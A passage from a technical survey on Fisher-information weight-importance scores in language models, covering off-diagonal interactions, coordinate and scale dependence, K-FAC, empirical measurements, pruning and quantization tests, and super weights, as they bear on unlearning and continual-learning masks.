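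Computing the score on text about the fact separates the two cases, unless the model's confidence has already driven the gradient to zero. This is feasible for a forget set, because the facts to be removed are known in advance. It is much harder for general knowledge, because the developer would need a retain set with text about every obscure town the model should still know.

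## What is lost by scoring each weight separately

Even a perfectly accurate Fisher diagonal describes only what happens when one weight moves and all the others stay fixed. But in unlearning, a mask that freezes the top 1 percent of weights in a 7-billion-parameter model leaves 6.93 billion free, and training moves them all at once in whatever direction lowers its loss.

The effect of changing weights together depends on the off-diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix. The entry $F_{ij}$ is positive if weights $i$ and $j$ tend to change the model's predictions in the same way, negative if they tend to change them in opposite ways, and near zero if their effects are unrelated.

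The full Fisher matrix for a model with 7 billion parameters would take about 200 billion gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Storing each symmetric pair only once would halve that. The diagonal takes 28 gigabytes.

Checking a known change $d$ doesn't require the whole matrix, because $d^\top F d$ is the average of $(g^\top d)^2$, which takes one gradient $g$ and one dot product per sampled output. Storing the matrix becomes a problem when a method, such as masking, has to choose among billions of weights before anyone knows how training will change them.

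### Many low scores can add up

Suppose $n$ weights all have the same score $c$ and identical gradients on every example. Every entry of their part of the matrix is then $c$, off the diagonal as well as on it. If all of them move by $d$, the predictions shift by

$$\tfrac12\, c\, n^2 d^2,$$

while the diagonal alone gives $\tfrac12\, c\, n\, d^2$. With a thousand weights, the true shift is a thousand times larger. If half the weights move by $+d$ and half by $-d$, their effects cancel and the predictions don't change at all, but the diagonal still gives $\tfrac12\, c\, n\, d^2$.

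Scoring each weight separately could miss a fact that is spread across many weights. In the yes-or-no example from the previous section, a single weight of 6.907 let the model answer correctly with probability 0.999. If that weight is replaced by a thousand weights of 0.0069 each, all added together, the diagonal formula predicts that deleting all of them will raise the loss by 0.000024. Including the off-diagonal terms raises the prediction to 0.024, but the actual rise is still 0.692.

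Identical gradients are the worst case. The size of $F_{ij}$ can't exceed $\sqrt{F_{ii}F_{jj}}$, so under the quadratic formula $n$ weights moving together never cause more than $n$ times the shift that the diagonal predicts. But weak correlations can also cause a large error. If the correlation between each pair of gradients is $\rho$, the diagonal underestimates the shift by a factor of $1+(n-1)\rho$. This factor is about 11 for a thousand weights with a correlation of 0.01, and about 1,000 for a million weights with a correlation of 0.001.

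Adding random noise to the weights is a common way to test importance scores, but it doesn't reveal this problem. When each weight moves independently, the off-diagonal terms $F_{ij} d_i d_j$ average to zero, so the diagonal correctly predicts the average shift. Missing off-diagonal terms therefore probably don't explain why noise in supposedly unimportant weights hurt Kirkpatrick and colleagues' Atari agent. Training is a harder test in this respect because it moves weights in a coordinated direction.

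Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, measured how much these interactions matter in GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. They sampled rows of the Hessian, each of which describes how one weight's gradient responds when other weights move. The largest entries linked weights feeding the same neuron, and entries linking different layers were far smaller. But there are so many cross-layer entries that, when all the weights moved in the direction of an actual training update, together they contributed about 15 times as much to the change in the gradient as entries for other neurons in the same layer, and over 400 times as much as entries for the same neuron. The ratios are rough because they come from averages of positive and negative numbers, and they concern the Hessian rather than the Fisher matrix. Still,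 they suggest that small interactions add up in a real transformer.

### The scores depend on the choice of coordinates

Imagine a model with two parameters, $u$ and $v$, in which only $u$ affects the predictions. Its Fisher matrix has 4 and 0 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the ranking is clear. Now describe the same model with two new parameters, $a=(u+v)/\sqrt2$ and $b=(u-v)/\sqrt2$, which amounts to turning the axes by 45 degrees. The matrix changes as follows:

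$$\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both parameters now score 2, so the scores no longer rank one above the other, although the model computes exactly what it did before. The parameters can still move freely in one direction, because raising $a$ and lowering $b$ by the same amount changes only $v$. The diagonal leaves out the off-diagonal entries, which contain this information.

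Many language models allow a rotation of this kind. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves this for transformers that use RMSNorm, which divides the residual-stream vector by its length between blocks. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so one can rotate the whole residual stream by applying the rotation to every matrix that writes to it, then undo the rotation in every matrix that reads from it. This changes all the individual weights without changing the outputs.

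RMSNorm usually has a learned scale for each coordinate, which one has to merge into the next matrix before rotating the model. Older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this subtraction singles out one direction and breaks the symmetry, so one has to rewrite the model in RMSNorm form before rotating it.

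Engineers already use these rotations. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate the stream so that its least active directions line up with single coordinates, then delete those coordinates. This removed up to 25 percent of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99 percent of its performance on standard tasks. *QuaRot* (2024) uses rotation to remove outliers, which are coordinates with unusually large values, so that the model can run on 4-bit numbers. Outliers also affect Fisher scores, because a weight's gradient is proportional to the input it multiplies. A weight that multiplies a coordinate with values ten times the usual size will tend to score a hundred times higher for that reason alone.

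Rotating the residual stream mixes the weights that feed into an MLP neuron with each other, and likewise the weights that lead out of it. It never mixes one neuron with another, because the MLP's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. The sum of the scores over all the weights feeding one neuron therefore stays the same under any such rotation. How that sum divides among the weights depends on the coordinates, and a random rotation would tend to spread it more evenly. Coordinate dependence is therefore less of a problem when comparing the incoming weights of two neurons as groups than when comparing individual weights within one neuron.

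### Scale

Scores also depend on how a model divides a multiplication between two matrices. A gated MLP computes

$$W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\circ (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big),$$

where $\circ$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Take one neuron, multiply its row of $W_{\text{up}}$ by 10, and divide its column of $W_{\text{down}}$ by 10. Nothing nonlinear acts on the $W_{\text{up}}$ branch by itself, so the two changes cancel exactly.

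The gradients do change. Each weight in the enlarged row now has to change ten times as much to have the same effect, so its gradient is a tenth of what it was and its score is a hundredth. Each weight in the shrunken column has a gradient ten times as large as before and a score a hundred times as large. The ratio between a score in the column and a score in the row has therefore changed by a factor of 10,000. The table shows this for two weights that start with equal values and equal scores.

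| | Up-projection weight | Down-projection weight |
|---|---|---|
| Value before | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Score before | 1 | 1 |
| Value after | 2 | 0.02 |
| Score after | 0.01 | 100 |
| Score × squared value, before and after | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The last row shows that multiplying the score by the squared weight, as Optimal Brain Damage does, solves the problem. Dividing a weight's forget-set score by its score on other data, as Foster and colleagues do for image classifiers, also works, because rescaling multiplies both scores by the same number. Rescaling doesn't change the EWC penalty either, because the squared distance a weight has to move grows by the same factor as its score shrinks. Rescaling most affects methods that build a mask by ranking the raw scores of a whole model and applying one cutoff.

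None of these fixes solves the rotation problem. In the two-parameter example, let $u=1$ and $v=0$. The pruning formula predicts damage of 2 from deleting $u$ and 0 from deleting $v$. After the rotation, $a$ and $b$ both equal 0.707, and the formula predicts damage of 0.5 from deleting each, so the two parameters are again tied. The predicted total is also wrong. It is 1, but deleting both parameters still deletes $u$ and does damage of 2.

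### The case for the coordinates a model already has

Defenders of the diagonal can reply that nobody randomly rotates a model before scoring it, and that training gives the original coordinates a special status. Nearly all language models are trained with Adam or a close variant, which divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradient. Rotating the coordinates can therefore change the path Adam takes, though it would not change the path of plain gradient descent.

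Maes and colleagues tested how much Adam depends on the coordinate axes by rotating the gradients, computing Adam's step in the rotated space, and rotating the step back. Randomly rotating all the parameters together slowed training by 16 percent for GPT-2 and 96 percent for a small image transformer. Adam works better in the ordinary coordinates than in random ones, so the squared gradients of individual weights capture something about the structure of a transformer.

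Two other results from the same experiments weaken the defense by showing that the ordinary coordinates, though better than random ones, are not the best available. Rotating only among the weights that feed the same neuron did no harm, and GPT-2 trained slightly better. GPT-2 trained noticeably better than in its ordinary coordinates when the rotation came from the main directions of each layer's gradient, found by singular value decomposition.

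Research on optimizers also suggests that the neuron is the natural unit. According to *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026), a transformer's Hessian becomes nearly block-diagonal during training, and each block within a layer contains the weights linked to one output neuron. *Adam-mini* (2024) replaces the average of squared gradients that Adam keeps for each weight with one mean per block. For most matrices, a block is the set of weights feeding one neuron. Its training runs closely resemble Adam's, so the differences between values within a neuron probably matter little for training.

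Some interpretability researchers, who study what the parts of a network compute, report that individual neurons often respond to recognizable concepts, which supports treating neurons as meaningful units. Rotating the residual stream also leaves the MLP neurons unchanged. But a neuron in a 7-billion-parameter model has thousands of incoming weights and thousands of outgoing ones. Weight-by-weight masks require each of these weights to have its own role, which doesn't follow from the neuron having a clear role.

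### K-FAC

K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, keeps many of the interactions that the diagonal discards. It works on one weight matrix at a time. Suppose the matrix takes an input vector $a$ and produces an output vector $s$, and let $h$ be the gradient with respect to $s$. The gradient for the weight connecting input $j$ to output $i$ is $h_i a_j$. The Fisher entry for two weights in the matrix is therefore the average of a product of four numbers, $h_i h_k a_j a_l$. K-FAC approximates this by multiplying two separate averages:

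$$\mathbb{E}[h_i h_k\, a_j a_l]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}[h_i h_k]\;\mathbb{E}[a_j a_l].$$

K-FAC reduces the whole block to two much smaller matrices, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients. A weight matrix with 11,008 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a typical size for an MLP in a 7-billion-parameter model, has 45 million weights. Its exact Fisher block has $2 \times 10^{15}$ entries, while the two K-FAC matrices have 138 million between them, about three times as many as the diagonal.

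*Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan, 2026) describes K-FAC as a change of coordinates. The main directions of the two small matrices define new axes for the layer, and each axis gets its own score. Rotating the residual stream rotates these axes along with the weights and leaves their scores unchanged, so the earlier objection doesn't apply. But K-FAC still ignores interactions between layers, which had the largest combined effect in Maes and colleagues' measurements.

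The product of averages can also underestimate weights that matter for rare facts. Suppose a weight's input and output gradient are both 1 on one token in a thousand and both 0 on the rest. Its true average squared gradient is 0.001, which the diagonal gets right. K-FAC multiplies the average squared input, 0.001, by the average squared output gradient, also 0.001, and gets 0.000001, so it makes this rarely used weight look even less important than the diagonal does. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that K-FAC can't represent weights whose rare activations and rare large gradients occur at the same moments.

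A refinement called EK-FAC partly corrects this. It keeps K-FAC's axes but measures the average squared gradient along each one directly, which takes one extra pass over the data according to *Under the Influence* (2026). The axes can still be wrong. Hong and colleagues compared these approximations on small networks that classify handwritten digits, using each one to predict how removing training examples would change the model. More faithful approximations generally gave better predictions, and EK-FAC beat K-FAC. In most of their settings, simplifying EK-FAC to K-FAC caused 35 to 70 percent of the total approximation error, more than any other simplification. They didn't test the diagonal or any transformers.

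### Direct comparisons

Few experiments compare the diagonal with a richer approximation on the same task. According to *Natural continual learning* (2021), Ritter and colleagues proposed in 2018 to replace the diagonal in EWC, a continual learning method, with K-FAC. *Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) cites earlier evidence that K-FAC preserves old knowledge better than the diagonal does.

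In *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator small enough that they could compute its full empirical Fisher. They found that the diagonal's relative error was close to 1.0, about the same as the error from replacing the whole matrix with zeros. This result is less bad than it sounds, because off-diagonal entries vastly outnumber diagonal ones in any large matrix, so even weak correlations push the error toward 1. The estimate also came from only 1,024 samples, few enough for many correlations to arise by chance.

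They also found that one direction dominated the matrix, because the gradients for different images nearly all pointed along the same line. They replaced the diagonal in EWC with that single direction, which takes no more storage. They tested both versions with distillation, which trains the new model to match the old one's outputs on generated images. On a sequence of 20 ImageNet tasks, the average image-quality score, where lower is better, was 48.5 with the single direction and 73.8 with the diagonal. Distillation alone scored 69.0, so adding the diagonal penalty made the images slightly worse. Without distillation, neither version was consistently better.

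The comparison may be unfair to the diagonal. Wang and colleagues report one penalty strength throughout, but van de Ven found that different ways of computing the Fisher can need very different strengths. Wang and colleagues' explanation for the single direction also depends on how diffusion models remove noise from images, so it gives no reason to expect the same pattern in a language model.

*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) showed that K-FAC is practical for larger language models. Ikram and colleagues computed it on Wikipedia text for five MLP down-projection matrices in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then changed 3,000 facts while blocking movement in high-curvature directions. Once the K-FAC statistics were computed, the edits took about four minutes. When prompts included question-and-answer context, the model gave the new answer to 80.5 percent of the edited questions,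 and its MMLU score stayed at 69.5. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 46.8 percent and reduced the model's score on grade-school mathematics from 73.5 to 50.0. The paper didn't include a diagonal version, so the gain could come from protecting high-curvature directions by any method rather than from using K-FAC. FisherEdit used the diagonal on the same model, but the two papers' results aren't comparable, since AlphaEdit scored 87.7 on CounterFact in one and 74.9 in the other.

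Wu and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the diagonal and K-FAC on a language model. They taught 1,125 invented facts to the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, then added the resulting weight changes to the version trained for reasoning, leaving out the parts they predicted from the Fisher would most disrupt its mathematical ability. For the diagonal, they multiplied each weight's score by its squared change and removed the changes with the highest products. For K-FAC, they did the same with directions instead of weights. After they removed 0.1 percent of the K-FAC directions, the model scored 99.5 percent on the new facts and 39.0 percent on three sets of competition problems. With the diagonal, they had to remove 1 percent of the individual changes to do as well.

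K-FAC located the interference more compactly than the diagonal, so it reached the same result while removing about a tenth as much. This doesn't mean K-FAC left more weights untouched, because each of its directions mixes all the weights in a matrix. The protected ability was competition mathematics, so the experiment doesn't show whether either method would protect a fact that the scoring text never mentions.

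## Measurements on models with billions of parameters, and tests by removing or rounding weights

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, computed the Fisher diagonal for four language models, the largest of which, Qwen3-32B, has tens of billions of parameters. They drew 200 texts at random from a corpus, cut each off at 1,024 tokens, and computed the empirical Fisher from one squared gradient per text. They then repeated the measurement on two more random sets of 200 texts to see how much it varied.

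### How the estimate depends on the procedure

Most of these steps involve a choice that can change the ranking, such as whether to square the gradient for each token or for each text. Ataee and Triantafillou sum the loss over all the tokens in a text and square the gradient of the total. Token gradients with opposite signs then cancel, as they do in a batch, and over a long text this can reverse a ranking.

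Suppose weight A has a gradient of either +0.1 or −0.1, at random, on each of 1,000 tokens, and weight B has a gradient of +0.01 on every token. Squaring each token's gradient and then adding the squares gives 10 for A and 0.1 for B, so A scores 100 times higher. Adding the gradients across the text and then squaring the sum gives about 10 on average for A and 100 for B, so B scores ten times higher. This second method favors weights whose gradients agree across the text, perhaps because changing them would fit the model to the text's topic or style. Summing the loss over each text also makes long texts count more than short ones.

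Another choice is whether to use the tokens in the data or the model's own predictions. *Breach in the Shield* (2025) describes how to use predictions without considering every possible token. To score Qwen2-7B on MMLU, it treats each question as a choice among the letters A, B, C and D. For open-ended prompts, it generates ten responses, cuts them off at the position of interest, and averages over the partial responses. The four-letter version takes little compute, but it measures only how a weight affects the choice of letter. A weight that matters only for writing out an answer in words could score close to zero.

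Numerical precision mostly affects the bottom of the ranking, which contains the weights that an unlearning mask allows to change. In the 16-bit format fp16, the smallest positive number is about 0.00000006, so squaring any gradient smaller than about 0.00017 gives exactly zero. The bfloat16 format can represent much smaller numbers but keeps only two or three significant digits. A running total of equal terms in bfloat16 stops growing at 256 times one term, so adding 600 equal squares gives less than half the correct total. Converting gradients to 32 bits before squaring and adding them largely avoids both problems.

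Ataee and Triantafillou work with logarithms and set a small minimum value, which prevents numerical errors but makes all scores below the minimum equal. They also had to load Qwen3-32B with its weights rounded to 4 bits, so its scores are for the rounded model rather than the original.

They scored seven matrices in every layer, four in attention and three in the MLP, and left out the token embeddings and normalization scales. In Llama-3.1-8B, the seven matrices contain about 7 billion of the model's 8 billion parameters, and 81 percent of those are in the MLPs. If a mask applies one cutoff to all the matrices, most of the protected weights can come from the matrices with the largest typical gradients. A separate cutoff for each matrix prevents this, but it assumes that every matrix has the same share of important weights. FisherEdit scores only down-projection matrices, so it does not compare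 different types of matrix.

The number of texts seems to matter less, at least when the ranking only has to be roughly right. *One Algorithm, Two Goals* (2026) used Fisher scores to select which parameters to fine-tune. A version labeled "1K," presumably for 1,000 examples, scored 45.20 overall, and the version that used the full pool scored 45.45, a difference within the noise. Changing the scoring rule had a larger effect, since a rule that took into account gradients on validation data and on data about abilities to preserve did 1.04 points better than the full Fisher version.

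Ataee and Triantafillou also tested smaller samples. They mainly measure how far a model's scores shift after unlearning, and cutting the sample from 200 texts to 52 changed one such shift only from 12.3 to 12.6 percent. But that figure summarizes billions of scores, so it can be stable even if many individual weights change rank, and a mask depends on individual weights.

### Which weights score highest

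A weight's gradient is proportional to its input, so a large input raises the scores of a whole column of a matrix, and a large output gradient raises the scores of a whole row. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, cite measurements of inputs in language models about 1,000 times the average size. Because the scores use squared gradients, the weights that multiply these inputs would score about a million times higher.

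The actual ratio would depend on the length of the text, because the most extreme inputs tend to occur at fixed token positions. If an extreme input appears at only one position in a 1,000-token text, the average score in its column would be about 1,000 times the typical score. Cutting the text to 100 tokens would raise the ratio to about 10,000. These estimates hold only if the output gradients are about the same size at every position, which may not be true.

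If large inputs produce many of the top scores, the same weights should score highest on very different kinds of text. Ataee and Triantafillou tested this by listing the top-scoring weights for several corpora and counting how many the lists shared. One comparison used MUSE-Books, an unlearning benchmark built from a fictional series. On Llama-3.1-8B, the top 10,000 weights for the passages to forget shared 53.5 percent with the top 10,000 for related passages to keep, and almost the same percentage with the top 10,000 for Wikipedia text. The lists for the passages to keep and for Wikipedia shared 74.8 percent. Two random lists of 10,000 out of 7 billion weights would share about 0.0001 percent.

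These overlaps are far larger than chance would produce, and Ataee and Triantafillou call the weights that score highly whatever the corpus a "backbone". The overlap partly supports using the score to protect general knowledge, since a list made from one kind of text would protect many of the weights that matter for another. But weights that multiply very large inputs would also score highly on every corpus, whether or not they hold any knowledge.

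The subject of the text does affect which weights rank highest. On WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, the top weights for the text to forget overlapped more with those for related text than with those for Wikipedia. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 6.9 percentage points for the top 1,000 weights, 1.2 points for the top 10,000 and 11.9 points for the top 100,000. Across two models and four benchmarks, related text had the larger overlap in 20 of 24 comparisons. The four exceptions all came from MUSE-Books, whose three collections contain only 4, 12 and 13 documents, so its lists of top weights may partly reflect the particular documents included.

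The longest of these lists covers about 0.0014 percent of the weights. A mask that freezes the top 1 percent of weights in Llama-3.1-8B would cover 70 million, 700 times as many. The overlap could be much lower, or higher, for a list of that length.

Rankings of whole layers also agree well across corpora. *NanoZK* (2026), which proposes a way to prove that a company ran the language model it claims, uses Fisher scores to decide which layers to check. Its layer rankings from Wikipedia text had a rank correlation of at least 0.88 with those from other natural-language text, including chat conversations, and of 0.79 with those from code. *Where to Adapt Matters* also uses the empirical Fisher diagonal to compare layers. Averaging over a layer's millions of weights removes most of the noise in individual scores, so stable layer rankings are weak evidence for stable weight rankings.

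### How scores change when the model changes

Most methods compute the scores once, before training starts, and reuse them. Lee, Jang and colleagues (*AIM*, 2026) checked whether the scores stay valid. Their method stops a model from identifying particular people in pictures by changing only its vision encoder, the part that processes images. It saves the Fisher diagonal in advance so that it doesn't need pictures of the other people later.

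They compared the diagonal before and after unlearning in LLaVA-1.5-7B, using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when all the scores keep the same proportions. The similarity was between 0.67 and 0.79 for the people the model should still recognize, and between 0.61 and 0.66 for the people it should forget.

The first change is fairly large, although Lee and colleagues describe it as modest. A cosine of 0.67 means that the list of scores, treated as a vector, moved by at least 74 percent of its original length, and a cosine of 0.79 means at least 61 percent. Random sampling probably doesn't explain the change, because two estimates made from different pictures of the people to be kept had a cosine of almost 0.99. The method divides each step by the Fisher score, so it moves low-scoring weights furthest, which may change the scores more than ordinary training would. The result is a reason to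 recompute a mask during a long unlearning run, although a language model may not behave like a vision encoder.

Ataee and Triantafillou made a similar comparison for language models, although their numbers are harder to interpret. The scores on the WMDP text shifted by 7.1 percent after they applied an unlearning method called RMU to Llama-3.1-8B, but by only 4.2 percent after gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the text it should forget. Gradient ascent also multiplied the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) on that text by about $10^{72}$, and a model this badly wrong should have far larger gradients than before.

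The percentages most likely describe changes in the logarithms of the scores. If so, a 7 percent change for a weight with an initial score of $10^{-10}$ means that its score rose or fell by a factor of five. The figures for attention and MLP weights support this reading, because they combine as if every weight counted about equally. With raw scores, the few largest would dominate the total.

Under either reading, attention scores changed more than MLP scores. For RMU, the shift on biology text was 9.4 percent in attention and 4.3 percent in the MLPs. For NPO, a method that lowers the probability of the text to be forgotten, the shifts were 16.6 and 11.1 percent.

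The study also illustrates why people use squared gradients as a substitute for curvature. Ataee and Triantafillou estimated the diagonal of the Hessian too, by nudging all the weights in random directions and measuring how the gradient changed. One unlearning method, ATU, left Llama-3.1-8B almost unchanged. The model's Fisher scores shifted by 0.03 percent, while its estimated Hessian diagonal shifted by 22 percent. Most of the larger shift is presumably noise, so the Fisher diagonal is much easier to measure consistently. That doesn't establish that the scores identify the right weights, and Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge that they had no independent record of where the knowledge was.

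### Reusing the optimizer's record

The Adam optimizer keeps a running average of squared gradients during training, and this average is close to a Fisher diagonal. *Fishers for Free?* (Li et al.) calls it the "Squisher" and uses it in place of a separately computed Fisher diagonal.

Adam squares the gradient of a whole batch at once, and it also mixes in gradients from earlier in training, when the weights had other values. With Adam's usual setting for the average (0.999), it covers roughly the last 1,000 steps. The table gives accuracy or an average benchmark score for five of the six applications that Li and colleagues tested.

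| Application | Model | Fisher | Adam's record | Baseline without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging eight models | T5-Large | 53.6 | 58.0 | 48.5 |
| Merging text classifiers | RoBERTa | 94.0 | 94.0 | 93.9 |
| Deleting 75% of weights | VGG-13 | 64.8 | 63.9 | 58.8 |
| Choosing fine-tuned weights to keep | BERT-Large | 82.4 | 82.3 | 73.2 |
| EWC on ten image tasks | Small image network | 76.0 | 75.3 | 61.8 |

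The sixth application used the scores to predict which dataset would be most helpful to train on before another. Both versions beat a rule that picked the largest dataset. For the text classifiers, the advantage over plain averaging was tiny, and it disappeared for the Fisher when Li and colleagues weighted the datasets by size.

Neither score was consistently better. When Li and colleagues merged the best checkpoint of each T5 model instead of the last one, the Fisher result rose from 53.6 to 59.0 and the result for Adam's record fell from 58.0 to 55.1. They suggest that Adam's record is less reliable early in training, while the weights are still changing quickly. Computing the Fisher for the eight models took about eight hours, whereas loading the saved record took less than a second.

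T5-Large, the largest of these models, has about 770 million parameters, and the EWC network for the ten image tasks had 393,088. The method may not transfer directly to much larger language models, because developers often train them with an optimizer setting of 0.95, at which the optimizer's record covers only about the last 20 steps. When Li and colleagues tried 0.95 in the EWC experiment, accuracy fell from 75.3 to 72.8 percent, still well above the 61.8 percent without a penalty. A more basic obstacle is that developers rarely release the optimizer's record with a model, so outsiders usually have to compute the scores themselves.

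### Deleting and rounding weights

The measurements so far describe the scores. Testing whether the scores identify important weights requires changing the weights and measuring how much worse the model performs. Compression research does this routinely, because it shrinks models by deleting weights (pruning) or storing them with fewer bits (quantization).

The two operations call for different rankings. For deleting a weight $w_i$, the predicted damage is the familiar $\tfrac12 F_{ii}w_i^2$. Rounding moves a weight only to the nearest value on a grid. If neighboring grid values are a distance $s$ apart, the average squared error is about $s^2/12$ whatever the size of the weight, and the predicted damage is

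$$\tfrac12 F_{ii}\cdot\frac{s^2}{12}=\frac{F_{ii}\,s^2}{24}.$$

The raw Fisher score therefore ranks weights correctly for rounding on a single grid, but a ranking for pruning must also account for each weight's size.

Rounding is an easier test for the diagonal because rounding errors are nearly random, so the interactions between weights mostly cancel. The changes are also usually small, which keeps them closer to the range where the quadratic formula holds. A ranking that works well for rounding could therefore fail when unlearning moves many weights together over a longer distance.

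Compression methods for language models reflect this difference. SqueezeLLM (2023) uses the Fisher diagonal for quantization, choosing the available values so that rounding changes high-scoring weights least. For pruning, The Optimal BERT Surgeon (2022) keeps the interactions within small blocks of weights, and The LLM Surgeon (2023) uses K-FAC.

*Cherry on Top* (Cui and Wang, 2024) takes another approach to quantization, storing a small set of critical weights in high precision and rounding the rest aggressively. Its 3-bit version of the chat model Vicuna-1.5 performed competitively with the 16-bit original. This is good evidence that rounding some weights does much more harm than rounding others, but weaker evidence for any particular ranking of the weights, since the result also depends on the rest of the method.

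A popular alternative for pruning doesn't use gradients at all. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), usually known as Wanda, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input, then removes the lowest-scoring weights for each output. Despite the different recipe, this is closely related to Fisher pruning. With $a_j$ for the input and $h_i$ for the output gradient, K-FAC's approximation splits the Fisher pruning score into two averages:

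$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[h_i^2a_j^2]\,w_{ij}^2\;\approx\;\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[h_i^2]\;\mathbb{E}[a_j^2]\,w_{ij}^2.$$

All the weights feeding one output share the factor $\mathbb{E}[h_i^2]$, so it can't affect their order. The rest of the expression is the square of Wanda's score. Within a single output, gradients can therefore improve on Wanda's ranking only when the sizes of the inputs and output gradients are correlated across tokens. This could happen for a weight that matters only for one rare subject.

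A fair comparison of rankings requires deleting the same number of weights with each. Li and colleagues did this on the VGG-13 image classifier, deleting weights by Fisher score, by Adam's record and at random.

| Weights deleted | Fisher | Adam's record | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 67.0 | 66.7 | 65.9 |
| 50% | 66.9 | 65.9 | 64.0 |
| 75% | 64.8 | 63.9 | 58.8 |

Removing 25 percent of the weights did little harm even when they were chosen at random, so pruning this lightly is a weak test of a ranking. At 75 percent, the Fisher score did clearly better than random selection. But the comparison did not include weight size or Wanda's score, and the network was an image classifier far smaller than current language models.

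*NanoZK* tested whole layers of language models by adding random noise to their weights, and found that the increase in perplexity correlated strongly with a layer's Fisher score. The correlation was highest when the noise was large enough to have a measurable effect but small enough for the Fisher approximation to hold. This supports the score as a measure of a layer's sensitivity. However, a layer is a very coarse unit, and random noise hides the interactions between weights that a mask also ignores.

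### Super weights

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that deleting a single weight, called a super weight, can leave a language model unable to write coherent text.

*The super weight*, Apple's summary of its researchers' discovery, describes how to find a super weight by running the model once, without gradients, and looking for sudden spikes in the inputs and outputs of the down-projection matrices. A super weight multiplies a large input and writes an extreme value into one coordinate of the residual stream, usually in an early layer. Later layers carry that value almost unchanged. Deleting the weight makes common function words such as "the" much more likely and meaningful words less likely.

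Subramanian and colleagues repeated the deletions on five models, using the published positions. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions where guessing scores about 25 percent.

| Model | Weights deleted | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | ARC-Easy before | ARC-Easy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
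| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 | Infinite | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 | Infinite | 80.8% | 25.1% |

A perplexity of 47,951 is equivalent to choosing evenly among 47,951 tokens, so OLMo-1B had lost nearly all its ability to predict text.

A weight's size doesn't show whether it is a super weight. Subramanian and colleagues deleted the two largest down-projection weights from each of five other models, and neither perplexity nor accuracy changed noticeably. This result alone is ambiguous because those models might not have any super weights. But Apple reports that removing thousands of other unusually large weights from a model that does have a super weight causes only slight damage, even when some of them are larger than the super weight.

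It is less clear whether the Fisher diagonal identifies super weights. Subramanian and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that it should. A super weight's input is around 1,000 times the average, so its squared gradient and curvature should be about a million times those of weights in the same row with ordinary inputs. However, they did not measure the curvature, and there are two complications with the argument.

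The first is that every weight in a column multiplies the same input. In OLMo-1B, a column of the down-projection matrix has 2,048 weights, and the large input raises the scores of all of them. Multiplying each score by the squared weight, as Optimal Brain Damage does, would help. The super weights are on average about 58 times as large as their neighbors, so their scores would rise by a further factor of about 3,400 relative to their neighbors' scores.

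The second is that a super weight may be less sensitive to small changes than its importance suggests. Most of these models divide the residual-stream vector by its length between blocks. When one coordinate dominates the length, increasing it by 1 percent mainly shrinks the other coordinates by about 1 percent, while removing it makes them much larger. If this happens with a super weight, its gradient could be modest even though deleting it is disastrous, as with the weight behind a well-learned fact. Anyone building a mask from Fisher scores could use the published positions of super weights to check that they are on the protected list, and add any missing ones by hand.

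Deleting the super weights from OLMo-7B made its perplexity over 4,000 times higher, yet the model still answered 60.5 percent of the science questions correctly. Subramanian and colleagues explain that a model can still rank four fixed answers correctly when it can no longer write. Much of its science knowledge must therefore have survived, which suggests that the deleted weights do not store those facts. They seem to act more like a volume control that every layer depends on. Such weights are well worth protecting, but their enormous effect on the loss doesn't mean that they contain much knowledge.

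How much a weight matters when deleted is also a poor guide to whether it should be trained. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only 4,096 super-weight positions in OLMo-1B, selected by size, accuracy on the science questions fell from 60.7 to 26.3 percent. Training 4,096 random weights from the same type of matrix raised accuracy to 64.2 percent, although they ran that comparison only once. Zhang and colleagues got most of the benefit of full training by updating the 0.1 percent of weights with the highest Fisher scores. These results don't conflict, because the experiments used different tasks and numbers of weights, but they suggest that different measures of importance select weights with very different roles.

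Testing parts of a model one at a time can miss those that are critical as a group. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that switching off four particular neurons together raised perplexity by up to five or six orders of magnitude, while switching off any one, two or three of them did only mild damage. A score computed separately for each neuron or weight cannot represent this redundancy. A mask based on such scores could leave all four neurons open to change because each seems unimportant on its own, and training could then disable them all.

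### What perplexity can hide

Super weights are easy to notice because deleting them ruins almost everything the model does. The loss of a rare fact is much harder to detect, especially since researchers who study compression commonly evaluate a model by its perplexity on ordinary text.

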